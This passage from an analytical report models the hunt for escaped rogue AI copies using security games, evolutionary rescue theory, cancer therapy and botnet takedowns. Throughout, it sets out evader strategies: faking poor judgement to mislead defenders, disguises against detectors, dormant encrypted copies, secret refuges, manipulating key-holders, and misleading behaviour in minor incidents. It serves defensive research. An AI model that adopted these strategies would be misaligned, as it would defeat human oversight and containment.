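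They then computed the defence that would work best against such attackers and compared it with two others. One assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The other, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker doesn't choose its best target, without modelling the attacker's errors. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes MATCH as the best method up to 2013. The table shows in how many of 22 games the defence based on the error model did significantly better or worse than each alternative.

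| Attackers | Alternative defence | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Experts, 8 targets | Assumes perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Even the experts were far from perfectly rational, and a defender who assumed they were did worse against them. The advantage over MATCH was smaller with the experts than with the workers, which might mean that it shrinks as attackers reason better. But there were fewer experts, which makes significant differences harder to detect, and the defence used weights estimated from the workers. Against the workers, an improved version of MATCH that borrowed the error model did almost as well as the defence.

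*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that modelling attackers' limited rationality also helped the defenders in a large field trial of TRUSTS, a system that schedules patrols on the Los Angeles Metro.

These models need data on the opponent, and people's choices can depend on things the model leaves out. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reanalyses the same kind of data and gives a target's position on the screen as an example. With only two 24-target games to learn from, a standard method barely did better than covering all targets equally. A defender could collect far more data on an AI by running a captured copy many times, but she would have to collect it again if a stronger model replaced that AI.

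### Planning for a weaker opponent

Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites, one worth 4 and the other worth 1. An attack on the guarded site fails, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If she expects the attacker to choose a site at random, she should always guard the site worth 4. Half of the attacks then hit the other site, so she predicts an average loss of 0.5. But an attacker who responds to her plan always attacks the unguarded site, and she loses 1 each time.

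The minimax strategy covers the first site with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The attacker's average gain is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 at the first site and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 at the second, so the defender loses 0.8 on average whichever site the attacker chooses. The table also includes a plan for defending against an attacker whose mistakes follow quantal response with λ = 0.9.

| Plan designed for | Coverage of the first site | Loss to a random attacker | Loss at λ = 0.9 | Loss to a best response |
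|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random attacker | 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| An attacker with λ = 0.9 | 94% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Any attacker (minimax) | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The minimax strategy does not exploit a weak opponent. If the attacker is either random or perfectly rational, the defender does better on average with the first plan unless the chance of perfect rationality is above 60%. A model of the attacker's mistakes may therefore be worth having against poachers or petty thieves, but the defender has little reason to count on mistakes from an AI that may reason better than she does.

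A clever attacker could also fake poor judgement. While the defender plays minimax, both sites give the attacker an expected payoff of 0.8, so it loses nothing by attacking at random. If the defender concludes from these attacks that it chooses badly and moves the guard to the first site for good, the attacker can switch to the second and gain 1 each time. A defender can learn how poachers behave from their repeated attacks, but a strategic evader could use repeated attacks to mislead her.

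The minimax guarantee holds against an evader of any intelligence, but only if the defender knows all the evader's options, randomises in a way the evader can't predict, and can compute the strategy. A cleverer evader can gain an advantage if any of these conditions fails.

The guarantee may also be very weak. With three guards and a thousand equally valuable sites, even the defender's best strategy lets 99.7% of attacks succeed.

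### Moves missing from the list

With three guards and ten equal sites, the defender covers each site 30% of the time and the evader succeeds 70% of the time. If the defender doesn't know about an eleventh site, the evader goes there and always succeeds. Had she known about it, she could have spread the guards over all eleven sites and held the evader to 73%. Her not knowing about the site therefore accounts for about 27 of the 30 percentage points the evader gains.

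Ordinary game theory cannot describe this situation, because it assumes that all players know which moves exist. Yossi Feinberg, and separately Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, developed *games with unawareness* to relax this assumption. In these models, each player has its own picture of the game, which may lack some moves, and of what the other players see. Each player does the best it can given that picture. In the example, the defender would be playing a ten-site game perfectly well, while the evader would be playing an eleven-site game and would know that the defender saw only ten.

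Halpern and Rêgo also allow a player to suspect that she is missing something. She then adds a "virtual" move to her picture of the game, which stands for whatever the opponent might do that she can't describe, and guesses how much harm it would do. That guess can guide a decision, but it can't restore the guarantee. Suppose the defender thinks there may be one unlisted site and can take one of the three guards off duty to look for it, which raises the evader's success at the listed sites from 70% to 80%. If the search is sure to find and close the unlisted site, it is worthwhile when she thinks the chance that one exists is above one in three. If the search would find it only half the time, that chance has to be above one in two.

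The defender can also learn from an attack. Once the evader has used the eleventh site, she can add it to her list and bring the evader's success rate back down to 73%. This works against thefts of moderate value but fails if the evader needs only one success, for instance because it then copies itself to places she can't reach.

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a well-known case of agents finding unlisted moves. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, and learned by trial and error over hundreds of millions of games. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. Eventually the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not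 known that their simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it.

The researchers wrote the rules of this world and still missed some of what the rules allowed. A defender on the internet knows much less about the environment she is defending. But the agents could fail millions of times without consequences, whereas a rogue AI that experimented as freely on real machines would probably give itself away. More capable agents may need fewer attempts. In the July 2026 incident that Graber modelled, the evaluation's designers had presumably not planned for the message board or the attack.

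Intelligence can also change the numbers in the defender's table. In the first example of the data centre and the home device, a disguise that cut the chance of finding a copy on a home device from 0.3 to 0.15 would lower the value of the game from 0.225 to about 0.129. With one sweep a day, the removal rate would drop from 0.255 to 0.138 per day. A population that copies itself at 0.2 per day would go from shrinking to growing, even though the defender still knew every hiding place.

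### Plans that people can carry out

People who try to be random tend to avoid repeating themselves. Suppose the defender with three guards and ten sites never guards the same site two nights running. Each site still has a guard 30% of the time, but an evader who knows where the guards were last night can go to one of those three sites and always succeed. An and Tambe say their systems were meant to fix this kind of predictability in human schedulers. A computer can draw the schedule instead, but many random number generators use a formula to compute each draw from a starting value, and an AI that learned that value could predict every draw. Generators designed for cryptography avoid this problem as long as the starting value stays secret.

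Guards also have to be able to follow the schedule. In early tests on the Los Angeles Metro, officers often had to interrupt their patrols to help lost travellers or make arrests. In the example with two sites, suppose other duties call the guard away from the first site for a tenth of his time there. Coverage then falls from 80% to 72%, and an attacker who notices can inflict an average loss of 1.12, which is more than the defender would have lost by keeping the guard at the first site permanently. If she expects the interruptions and assigns the guard there 87% of the time, she loses 0.87. Tambe's group dealt with the problem by putting the schedules on the officers' phones and updating them after each interruption.

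The defender's judgement can be biased too. People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, a pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built into their *prospect theory*. Under a common formula for this bias, a 20% chance feels like 26% and an 80% chance feels like 69%. A defender who sees probabilities this way thinks the minimax coverage leaves the valuable site too exposed. She therefore guards that site 88% of the time, the point at which the two risks feel equal to her, and the attacker then attacks the other site and inflicts a loss of 0.88.

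Most research on limited rationality in security games is about the attacker's mistakes, but *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) models mistakes by both sides. The smaller the defender's expected loss from an investment, the more likely she is to choose it, and the attacker sees her choice before responding. Suppose the guard has to stay at one site in full view. The defender loses 1 if she guards the site worth 4, and loses 4 if she guards the other. With λ = 1, she makes the worse choice about 5% of the time, so her average loss is 1.14 against an attacker who makes no mistakes.

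A defender can correct many of these errors by having software draw up the schedule and checking whether people follow it. The biases probably do more damage earlier, when people decide how much each site is worth, because the software has to rely on those figures.

### Games too large to solve

There are more than 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at a hundred sites, but if any guard can go to any site, the defender doesn't have to give each placement a probability. Only the probability that each site is guarded matters, so she needs just a hundred numbers. The problem is harder when travel and working hours limit where guards can go. Air marshals, for example, have to fly sequences of flights that fit together. An and Tambe explain that the algorithm behind ARMOR could not handle the number of possible schedules, so IRIS uses a faster one that handles thousands of flights a day. When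 they wrote, randomised checkpoints across a whole city were still too large a problem to solve.

In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý, Ling and colleagues study games in which both sides choose routes through a network over a fixed number of steps. With three choices at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion routes. The game still has a value, but finding the strategy that secures it may be very hard.

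How hard it is to find an equilibrium depends on what happens when the defender catches the attacker. If the attacker pays a fine each time and continues, like a driver caught speeding, the total fine depends only on how often each side uses each link at each step. On a map with 1,000 places and three links out of each, that is at most 60,000 numbers per side over 20 steps. A computer can then find an equilibrium in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. If the first capture ends the journey, the problem is *NP-hard*. No known method solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

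A small example from Černý and colleagues shows why the second case is harder. The attacker chooses between an upper and a lower path twice, while the defender chooses a side once and stays there. If the attacker pays a fine for each encounter, it can toss a coin at each stage and expect to pay one fine, and no strategy does better. If one capture ends the game, the attacker has to use the same side both times, because a route that changes sides is certain to meet the defender. Its second choice therefore has to depend on its first, so a list of how often it uses each link no longer fully describes its strategy.

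For these harder games, Černý and colleagues first solve a small game limited to a short list of routes. They then find each side's best reply to the other's strategy among all possible routes, add those replies to the list and solve again. Once neither side can gain more than a small amount ε from a new route, the solution is within ε of an equilibrium. They tested the method on maps that included Lower Manhattan and Bakhmut, and found that the equilibria used only a tiny share of the possible routes. The values of the targets and the structure of the map often affected the running time more than the map's size did.

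So a defender who can't find the exact solution may still get a guarantee that is nearly as good. If she knows that no reply gains the evader more than ε above the value of the game, then ε is the most she can lose through imperfect calculation, however clever the evader is. But to establish ε she needs to find the evader's best reply, which can be intractable in the harder games. The evader faces the same difficulty and may not find the reply that would hurt her most. Computation is probably the least worrying of the three conditions, because a larger computer or a better algorithm helps with it, while neither reveals a hiding place missing from the model.

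### Limits that bind any evader

A defender who can't list everything the evader might do could try to rule out whole classes of moves instead. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater propose this in a 2025 RAND report, which they summarise in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They argue that even a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so security engineers could build safeguards on those limits. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible. They want safeguards that slow the AI down, make its attacks require more resources and increase the chance that somebody notices.

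In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As they assume greater abilities for AIvan, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a *one-time pad*, a random key that is as long as the message and that they never use again. Without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with what AIvan intercepts, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan read it. The security of a one-time pad has been proved mathematically, whereas ordinary encryption, including the kind meant to resist quantum computers, relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. A superintelligence might find a way to solve them that people have missed.

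AIvan could also try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the AI, and that systems can require several people to agree. Suppose five people have to agree and the AI has an independent 20% chance of persuading each one. It then persuades all five about three times in 10,000. If each person who refuses reports the attempt half the time, there is an 8% chance that nobody reports it. But if there were a 5% chance that a single argument, threat or forged order would work on all of them, the AI would succeed at least 5% of the time however many people had to agree.

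*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that people have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that wasn't connected to the internet. Shielding and encryption fail if somebody can manipulate the people who use them, and limiting bandwidth doesn't help if an attack needs very little. The commentary also argues that there would probably not be time to test and improve the safeguards if AI advanced quickly. It still supports hardening infrastructure, because this would help against a dangerous AI whoever had built it.

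The objections are strong against existing systems but weaker against physical limits. Stuxnet could cross an air gap on storage devices that people carried, without breaking any law of physics. The defenders had ruled out the network route but left this one open. A physical limit guarantees only that a particular move is impossible, so someone still has to check that no other move achieves the same thing.

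Gruetzemacher, who builds on this work, faces the same difficulty. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they design systems around constraints it can't escape. For instance, a check built into robots' hardware could stop them working unless they regularly received cryptographic authorisation from people. Power plants could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. But he also calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions under which people could still regain control, and expects that experts would have to keep revising it. The list could have gaps for the same reason as the defender's list of sites.

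The most dependable limits for containing a population are probably those on copying. Even a very clever copy can't send its weights faster than its connection allows, although it might shrink them or find another connection. It also needs hardware and electricity to run. Cutting the network works however clever the copy is, as long as the defender hasn't overlooked a link.

The same limits can help the evader when the defender is trying to eradicate it. If a dormant copy has encrypted its weights properly, a defender who finds the file can't read it any more than AIvan can read Alice's message. The defender could delete every encrypted file she can't account for, but most of them would belong to ordinary people and businesses. She can also check only so many machines in a day. Vermeer concluded in his study of shutdowns and hunter AI that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against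 a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. His two conclusions are compatible, because safeguards built in advance can reduce what an escaped AI can do even if they don't help anyone find all its copies.

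## Which conclusions of rescue theory survive?

A new method of searching for rogue AIs acts on their population like an antibiotic on an infection. A copy that the method cannot find is like a resistant bacterium, whose descendants may restore the population. Evolutionary rescue theory describes when such recoveries happen. Bacteria acquire resistance by accident, but a capable AI could work out how to evade the search, perhaps before it begins. Only some of the theory's conclusions depend on resistance arising by accident.

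### The race between decline and adaptation

Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt coined the term "evolutionary rescue" in 1995. They considered a population that can no longer replace itself after an abrupt change in its environment. They compared how long the population takes to shrink to a size at which chance events could easily wipe it out with how long it takes to adapt enough to grow again.

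Suppose a population of 10,000 shrinks by 1% per generation, but one individual carries a variant that grows by 2%. The common type takes about 460 generations to fall to 100, while the variant takes only about 230 to reach 100. If the common type instead shrinks by 2% and the variant grows by 1%, the common type falls to 100 in about 230 generations and the variant takes about 460 to reach 100, so the population spends more than 200 generations below 100. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reports that Gomulkiewicz and Holt concluded that rescue requires a large initial population and a change that is not too severe.

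This comparison treats the variant's growth as certain, but most new variants disappear by accident while they are rare. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, included that risk. They found that new mutations rescue the population with a probability of about

P = 1 − exp(−2·N0·u·(s − r)/r)

where

- N0 is the size of the population when the environment changes
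- u is the chance per individual and generation of a mutation that could rescue the population
- r is the fraction by which the common type shrinks each generation
- s is the variant's advantage over the common type, so the variant grows by about s − r per generation.

During the decline, an average of N0·u/r such mutations appear. Each escapes early loss with probability about 2(s − r). The product is the average number of successful mutations, and the exponential is the chance that there are none. The formula applies only if s exceeds r, because otherwise the variant shrinks too.

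For N0 = 10,000, u = 0.000001, r = 0.01 and s = 0.03, one such mutation appears on average. Each has a 4% chance of escaping early loss, so the population has a 3.9% chance of surviving. If r doubles to 0.02, half as many mutations appear and each is half as likely to escape early loss, so the population's chance of surviving falls to 1.0%.

The population may also contain the variant before the environment changes. In the example with r = 0.01, variants already present rescue the population 2.2% of the time if they previously had a 1% disadvantage, and 10.5% of the time if they previously made no difference. Harmless variants rescue the population more often because they can become fairly common by chance. The chance of rescue depends on the number of copies of the variant, not its share of the population. With s − r = 0.02, about 75 copies give a 95% chance of rescue. In their later paper,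 Orr and Unckless showed that variants already present are more likely than new mutations to rescue the population if their initial share exceeds u/r, which is one in 10,000 here.

With the same values, their method implies that the average size of populations rescued by a few copies already present falls for about 177 generations, to about 2,600 individuals, before it starts to rise.

### Environments that keep changing

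Michael Lynch and Russell Lande, and later Reinhard Bürger and Lynch, modeled a change that never stops, in which the best value of some trait, such as body size, moves by k each generation. Selection becomes stronger as the population falls behind. If the population survives, it eventually evolves as fast as the best value moves and follows it at a constant distance, called the lag.

In a simplified version, the trait changes by V·L/W per generation. Here L is the lag, V is the heritable variation in the trait, and W measures how wide a range of trait values does well. The lag therefore settles at L = k·W/V. If the population would grow at rate R without a lag, it grows at R − L²/(2W) with one. It can keep up only if

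k < V·√(2R/W)

This is the *critical rate of change*. With the trait measured in standard deviations, V = 0.4, W = 20 and R = 0.1 give a critical rate of 4% of a standard deviation per generation. If the environment changes faster, the population shrinks, loses variation and falls further behind. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that it gets no chance to catch up, whereas a population can recover after a single abrupt change.

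Bürger and Lynch thought the maximum sustainable rate of change was typically about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, but might be as low as 1%. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from field data. Only 5% survived for 240,000 generations, and Pagel and colleagues put the maximum sustainable rate at 2–4% or less. They warn that a population can change at a steady pace and seem to be keeping up while it falls further behind, then die out abruptly.

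Individuals can also adjust without evolving. *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* applies a model of this to wild birds, whose egg-laying dates respond to temperature. If the birds make 80% of the necessary change themselves, only the other 20% has to evolve, so the critical rate is five times as high.

### Experiments with yeast and bacteria

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested the theory in 2009 by exposing hundreds of yeast populations to normally lethal concentrations of salt. Some populations recovered within 25 generations. The experiment also showed a clear threshold in population size, since a population had to be large enough to contain resistant individuals and to avoid dying out by chance.

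*Adaptation and evolutionary rescue in metapopulations experiencing environmental deterioration* (Bell and Gonzalez, 2011) describes a larger experiment that raised the stress at three rates in groups of connected yeast populations. According to McGill University, the experiment tracked more than 2,000 populations over several months. Rescue depended on how severe the stress was, how quickly it increased and how much the yeast had experienced it before.

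*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* separates the effects of population size and variation in bacteria. Large populations survived an otherwise lethal antibiotic more often than small ones, and among populations of the same size, the more varied ones survived more often.

*Modeling evolutionary rescue*, a review of the field by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, finds theory and experiments broadly consistent. That agreement supports the theory for microbes, but the experiments could not test populations that foresee the treatment.

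### The verdicts

| Conclusion of rescue theory | For an evader that plans | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| If no available variant can grow, the population dies out | Holds | The proof allows any plan |
| A larger population survives more often | Holds in altered form | More copies also leave more leads |
| A faster decline lowers the odds of rescue | Holds in altered form | It leaves less time for research, but not for earlier preparation |
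| There is a critical rate of change | Holds in altered form | The limit is how fast the evader invents |
| Variants arise in proportion to numbers | Fails | The evader can design what it needs |
| Small populations die by chance | Holds in altered form | The evader can choose to take fewer risks |
| Refuges and existing variation raise survival | Holds more strongly | The evader can seek out the one and prepare the other |
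| A falling count does not prove success | Holds more strongly | The evader can hide or shrink on purpose |
| Adaptation barely prolongs a doomed population | Fails | Copies can go into storage |

Only the verdict in the first row is a theorem about evaders that plan. The others are arguments from models, and nobody has tested them on a rogue AI population.

### A bound that holds against any plan

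Let N_t be the number of copies at time t, including dormant ones. Suppose the population shrinks by at least κ·N_t copies per day on average, net of new copies, whatever the evader does and whatever has happened so far. The copies may coordinate, foresee the defender's moves and change their policy at any time.

The expected number of copies, E[N_t], then falls at a rate of at least κ·E[N_t]. This means that exp(κt)·E[N_t] can never rise. It starts at N0, so

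E[N_t] ≤ N0·exp(−κt)

The number of copies is always a whole number, so every outcome with a survivor adds at least its own probability to this average. The chance that any copy survives therefore cannot exceed the average:

P(at least one copy at time t) ≤ N0·exp(−κt)

For N0 = 1,000 and κ = 0.05 per day, the bound falls to 1% after ln(100,000)/0.05 ≈ 230 days. Starting with ten times as many copies adds only 46 days, but halving κ doubles the time to about 460 days. Unlike the usual formulas for extinction times, the proof does not assume that copies live or die independently.

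The condition is hard to meet because κ has to be the loss rate under the evader's best policy, which may include keeping copies dormant. Suppose 2% of running copies are lost per day, but the defender finds only 0.5% of stored copies per day. Then κ is 0.005, and the bound takes more than six years to reach 1%. If the evader can store copies somewhere the defender never looks, κ is zero and the bound never falls. The defender must also maintain the loss rate when very few copies remain.

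The evader may have a policy the defender has not thought of. If the chance of this is 5%, the chance of a survivor is at most 5% plus the bound for the policies the defender has considered, and waiting longer cannot bring that total below 5%. Similarly, in biological rescue the common type declines at a known rate, but the population survives because a variant appears that does not decline.

### Numbers and new variants

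In Orr and Unckless's formula, the number of new variants is proportional to the number of individuals, because mutations occur whether or not the population needs them. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this assumption in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria, exposed each to a lethal virus and counted the survivors. A few cultures had very many survivors, because a resistant mutant had arisen early by chance and multiplied before the exposure. If the virus had caused the resistance, the counts should have been similar across cultures. Uecker and colleagues note that this was essentially a rescue experiment, although the term did not exist yet.

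An AI could look for a disguise because it needs one. The number of useful variants therefore need not be proportional to the number of copies, since a single copy with enough computing time might find a disguise and a thousand identical copies might all try the same ideas and fail.

A copy that finds a disguise could also share it with other copies. In the example with r = 0.01, a rescuing mutation appears once on average during the decline, but it has a 96% chance of dying out early because it starts in a single individual. If every remaining individual could adopt the mutation immediately, the population would survive about 63% of the time instead of 3.9%. But sharing requires messages, which defenders might intercept.

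For the same reason, combining defences may help less than it does in medicine. Doctors treat HIV, tuberculosis and malaria with several drugs at once. If resistance to each of two drugs arises once in a million divisions, resistance to both arises by chance in the same division only once in a trillion. An AI, however, could work out how to beat each defence in turn before exposing itself to either. If each solution took ten days, the pair would take twenty. A second defence therefore adds to the AI's work instead of multiplying it, though it also gives the defender another chance to detect the AI.

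A larger population is more likely to have at least one copy escape, but it also has more copies that could lead the defender to the rest. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of escaping a search and, independently, a 0.2% chance of holding information that exposes every other copy. The population then survives 18% of the time with ten copies, 71% with 100, and only 14% with 1,000. An evader that can choose its size is most likely to survive with about 120 copies in this example. If it can keep the copies ignorant of one another, adding more no longer lowers its chance of survival.

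Even in biology, larger populations are not always safer, so size alone is an unreliable guide to survival. In *Surviving environmental change*, Tanaka and Wahl (2022) found that populations of intermediate size can be the least likely to survive. A variant that helps after the change but does slight harm before it can become common by chance in a small population, while selection keeps it rare in a medium-sized one. A very large population usually contains enough copies even when the variant is rare. This explanation does not apply to an evader that chooses its variants.

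### Time and luck

A faster decline leaves the evader less time to develop a countermeasure during the hunt. If the research needs running copies, a population of 1,000 that shrinks by 5% a day can supply 20,000 copy-days of work before it dies out, compared with 10,000 at 10% a day. This total is N0 divided by the rate of decline, like the factor N0/r in the rescue formula. The evader needs none of this time if it prepared the countermeasure beforehand.

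A weak search gives the evader information about the defender's methods, and copies that survive it can prepare for a stronger one, which favours surprise over gradual escalation. In the yeast experiments, previous exposure to salt also affected rescue, although yeast adapts by selection and an AI could adapt by reasoning. Deliberate escalation, which Gruetzemacher recommends to limit the harm from containment measures, therefore has a drawback against an evader that learns.

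Harsher measures do not always work better in biology either. Uecker and colleagues explain that stronger stress leaves less time for a resistant mutant to appear, but also removes competitors that would have slowed its spread. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, add that new mutations decide the outcome only within a fairly narrow range of stress. The population survives without them under milder stress and dies out despite them under harsher stress. An evader that can redesign itself might survive over a wider range.

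There may still be a critical rate of change, but generations and heritable variation would not determine it. Suppose the defender regularly releases a new detector, and the evader needs five days to find a disguise against each one. The population grows by 8% a day while its disguise works and shrinks by 24% a day while it doesn't. Its size holds steady when it is exposed a quarter of the time, so to shrink it the defender must release a new detector more often than every 20 days. If the evader needs only one day, the defender must release one more often than every four days.

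If the evader predicts the next detector and has a disguise ready, the exposed period disappears. The defender can then win only by breaking disguises faster than the evader can invent them. The evader would be like the birds that adjust their laying dates without waiting for evolution, except that it could adjust before the detector changes. Unlike the species in Lynch and Lande's models, a population that has fallen behind could also store some copies and return them to service once a running copy has found a new disguise.

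Small populations of AI copies can still die out by chance, but they can reduce this risk by copying at the safest rate instead of the one that makes the population grow fastest. In the earlier model of copying and exposure, doing so lowers the chance that ten copies all leave no lasting descendants from 0.6% to 0.03%. Even a large population can die out suddenly if all of its copies share a flaw.

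### Refuges, preparation and falling counts

Uecker and colleagues explain that many models of pesticide resistance are not strictly models of rescue, because farmers usually cannot eradicate the pest. Some land is left unsprayed, and insects keep arriving from elsewhere. Unsprayed land is a refuge, and refuges are more dangerous when the evader can plan. Suppose no search can reach 1% of machines. If 100 copies choose machines at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one lands in this refuge. If the evader knows which machines are safe, it needs only one copy. So the defender has good reason to keep gaps in the search secret, even if it can safely publish how often it searches other machines.

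Farmers sometimes leave part of a field untreated so that susceptible insects survive there and mate with resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. Copies of a program do not mate, so the defender would not get this benefit from leaving some of them alone.

Existing variation also helps a planning evader more than it helps pests. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* reports that pest populations usually contain no resistant individuals before farmers apply a pesticide. An AI could guess which detectors the defender will use and prepare several designs in advance. Designs based on wrong guesses may be useless, but one that survives may be enough.

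This also makes the size of the population a poor measure of success. Even without planning, the average rescued population in the earlier example loses about three quarters of its members before it grows again, so a defender who sees the count falling cannot tell whether the population will recover or die out. A planning evader could make copies dormant or slow its copying to make the defender relax. The defender can plant test files to check whether the searches still work, which cannot be learned from a count of known copies.

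*Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* finds that evolution does little to lengthen the life of populations that eventually die out, as Gomulkiewicz and Holt had suspected. This finding would not hold for copies that can go into storage. In the earlier example of a shrinking population, storage made the population last more than five times as long.

### Cancer treatment as a game

The closest worked-out comparison is cancer therapy, which Kateřina Staňková and her co-authors model as a Stackelberg game with the physician as leader and the tumour cells as followers. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* explains that the physician has an advantage because she can anticipate and steer the tumour's evolution, while the cells can adapt only to present and past treatment.

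In a model from *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*, the physician chooses a drug dose between zero and the most the patient can tolerate. Some cells always remain sensitive to the drug. The resistance of the others evolves in response to the dose, so each dose affects how well later doses work.

*The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* points out that a physician who follows a protocol fixed in advance is not really a player, even if the protocol adjusts the dose. A player chooses the treatment to achieve a goal, taking into account how the cells will respond. The goal could be a cure, a stable tumour that the patient can live with, or a delay of the worst outcomes. For defenders against a rogue AI, the corresponding goals would be eradication, containment and gaining time.

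A simple calculation shows why the highest dose can be a mistake. Suppose a tumour is at 75% of its maximum size, and resistant cells amount to 1% of that maximum. Resistant cells grow by 2% a day when they have plenty of room, but crowding slows them in proportion to the tumour's size. If the full dose kills all sensitive cells at once, the resistant ones bring the tumour back to 75% in about 285 days. If the physician instead adjusts the dose to hold the tumour at 75%, the resistant cells grow by only 0.5% a day and take about 863 days to replace the sensitive ones. This helps only if the patient can live with a tumour of that size. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* cites a more detailed model by Pressley and colleagues, in which an adaptive protocol always delayed progression compared with the maximum tolerable dose.

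The delay depends on competition between sensitive and resistant cells. AI copies that act as one player could end this competition by all adopting the resistant design, or by shutting down the sensitive copies to make room for resistant ones. If every tumour cell in the example became resistant on the first day, the physician could not hold the tumour at 75%. The AI population could also keep its visible part small if it knew that the defender searched less when few copies were visible.

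Another example isolates the value of anticipation. Suppose the defender has two scanners and can run one each day, while a copy can disguise itself against only one at a time. A copy that only reacts disguises itself against the scanner the defender used yesterday. The table compares how often the defender finds this copy with how often it finds one that can work out a fixed schedule.

| Defender's plan | The copy reacts to yesterday's scan | The copy anticipates |
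|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the scanners | 100% | 0% |
| Choose a scanner at random each day | 50% | 50% |

The defender can win every time by staying one step ahead of a follower that cannot anticipate its moves, but the same plan always fails against a follower that can. Choosing at random raises the success rate to 50%, the value of the game, but the defender can no longer do better by steering the follower.

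Staňková and her co-authors also advise physicians to set a goal for treatment, plan for resistance and review each case to improve their assumptions for later patients. The first two suggestions apply to a rogue AI with little change. Learning from earlier cases is less reliable, because a tumour is not influenced by how other patients were treated, but a rogue AI might read the reviews of earlier incidents, or behave misleadingly in a minor incident to influence how defenders respond to the next one.

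An evader's ability to anticipate does not always hurt the defender. The attacker in *FlipIt* gives up when the defender announces frequent resets, whereas tumour cells could not respond to such an announcement. A defender facing an evader that plans is therefore less able to exploit delays in its reactions, but may be able to deter the evader if the evader has something to lose.

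## What have hunts for hidden botnets shown?

A *botnet*, a network of computers that criminals control through malware, is the closest thing to a rogue AI population that defenders have hunted. The malware often spreads by itself, while human operators send it orders from *command servers* and change tactics when defenders respond. In a takedown, defenders usually try to cut this connection by seizing the servers or the domain names that lead to them. They can also redirect those names to a server of their own, a *sinkhole*, which records every infected machine that tries to connect.

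### Infected machines that nobody cleaned

The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had just released a patch, but a third of computers still lacked it in January 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) describes how the operators communicated with the infected machines. Every day, each machine tried to contact 250 new domain names generated by a formula. Defenders had to block every name, because the operators needed to register only one.

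A working group of companies, domain registries and researchers mostly managed this, but made small mistakes twice in March 2009. The operators used these mistakes to update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names a day and could pass updates directly from machine to machine. If defenders miss an average of one name in 10,000, they will miss at least one on about 2.5% of days when the daily list has 250 names, and on more than 99% of days when it has 50,000.

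The working group still separated most of the botnet from its operators, who later abandoned it. But the worm could copy itself without orders, and infections didn't peak until around the end of 2010. The number of infected machines then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, 37% in the median country. Six years after the sinkholing, nearly a million machines still carried the worm.

A constant removal rate would produce a steady percentage decline. The median corresponds to a rate of about 0.47 per year, at which the last of a million machines would survive for about 31 years, by the formula for the last copy. In the slowest countries, the number fell by only 23% a year, and the last of 100,000 machines there would survive for more than 46 years. Old computers break down, so the botnet may disappear sooner. However, Asghari and colleagues found that in many countries Conficker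 disappeared more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows, so its victims apparently replaced their computers later than other people.

The sinkhole logged most infected machines about once a day, but they stayed infected, even though the search models assume that finding a copy is the hard part. Several countries had set up national centres that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. Two North American providers told them that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, while others soon caught the worm again. The removal rate therefore depends on how quickly people find a copy and what they do afterwards.

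Reinfection can keep a botnet alive indefinitely. The Mozi botnet infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023, someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the infected devices a program that deleted the malware and took its place. About two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted an average of 12,500 infected devices a day. Studies before the takedown had counted 10,000 to 20,000. They saw no new versions of the malware and no new commands in *MoZombie*.

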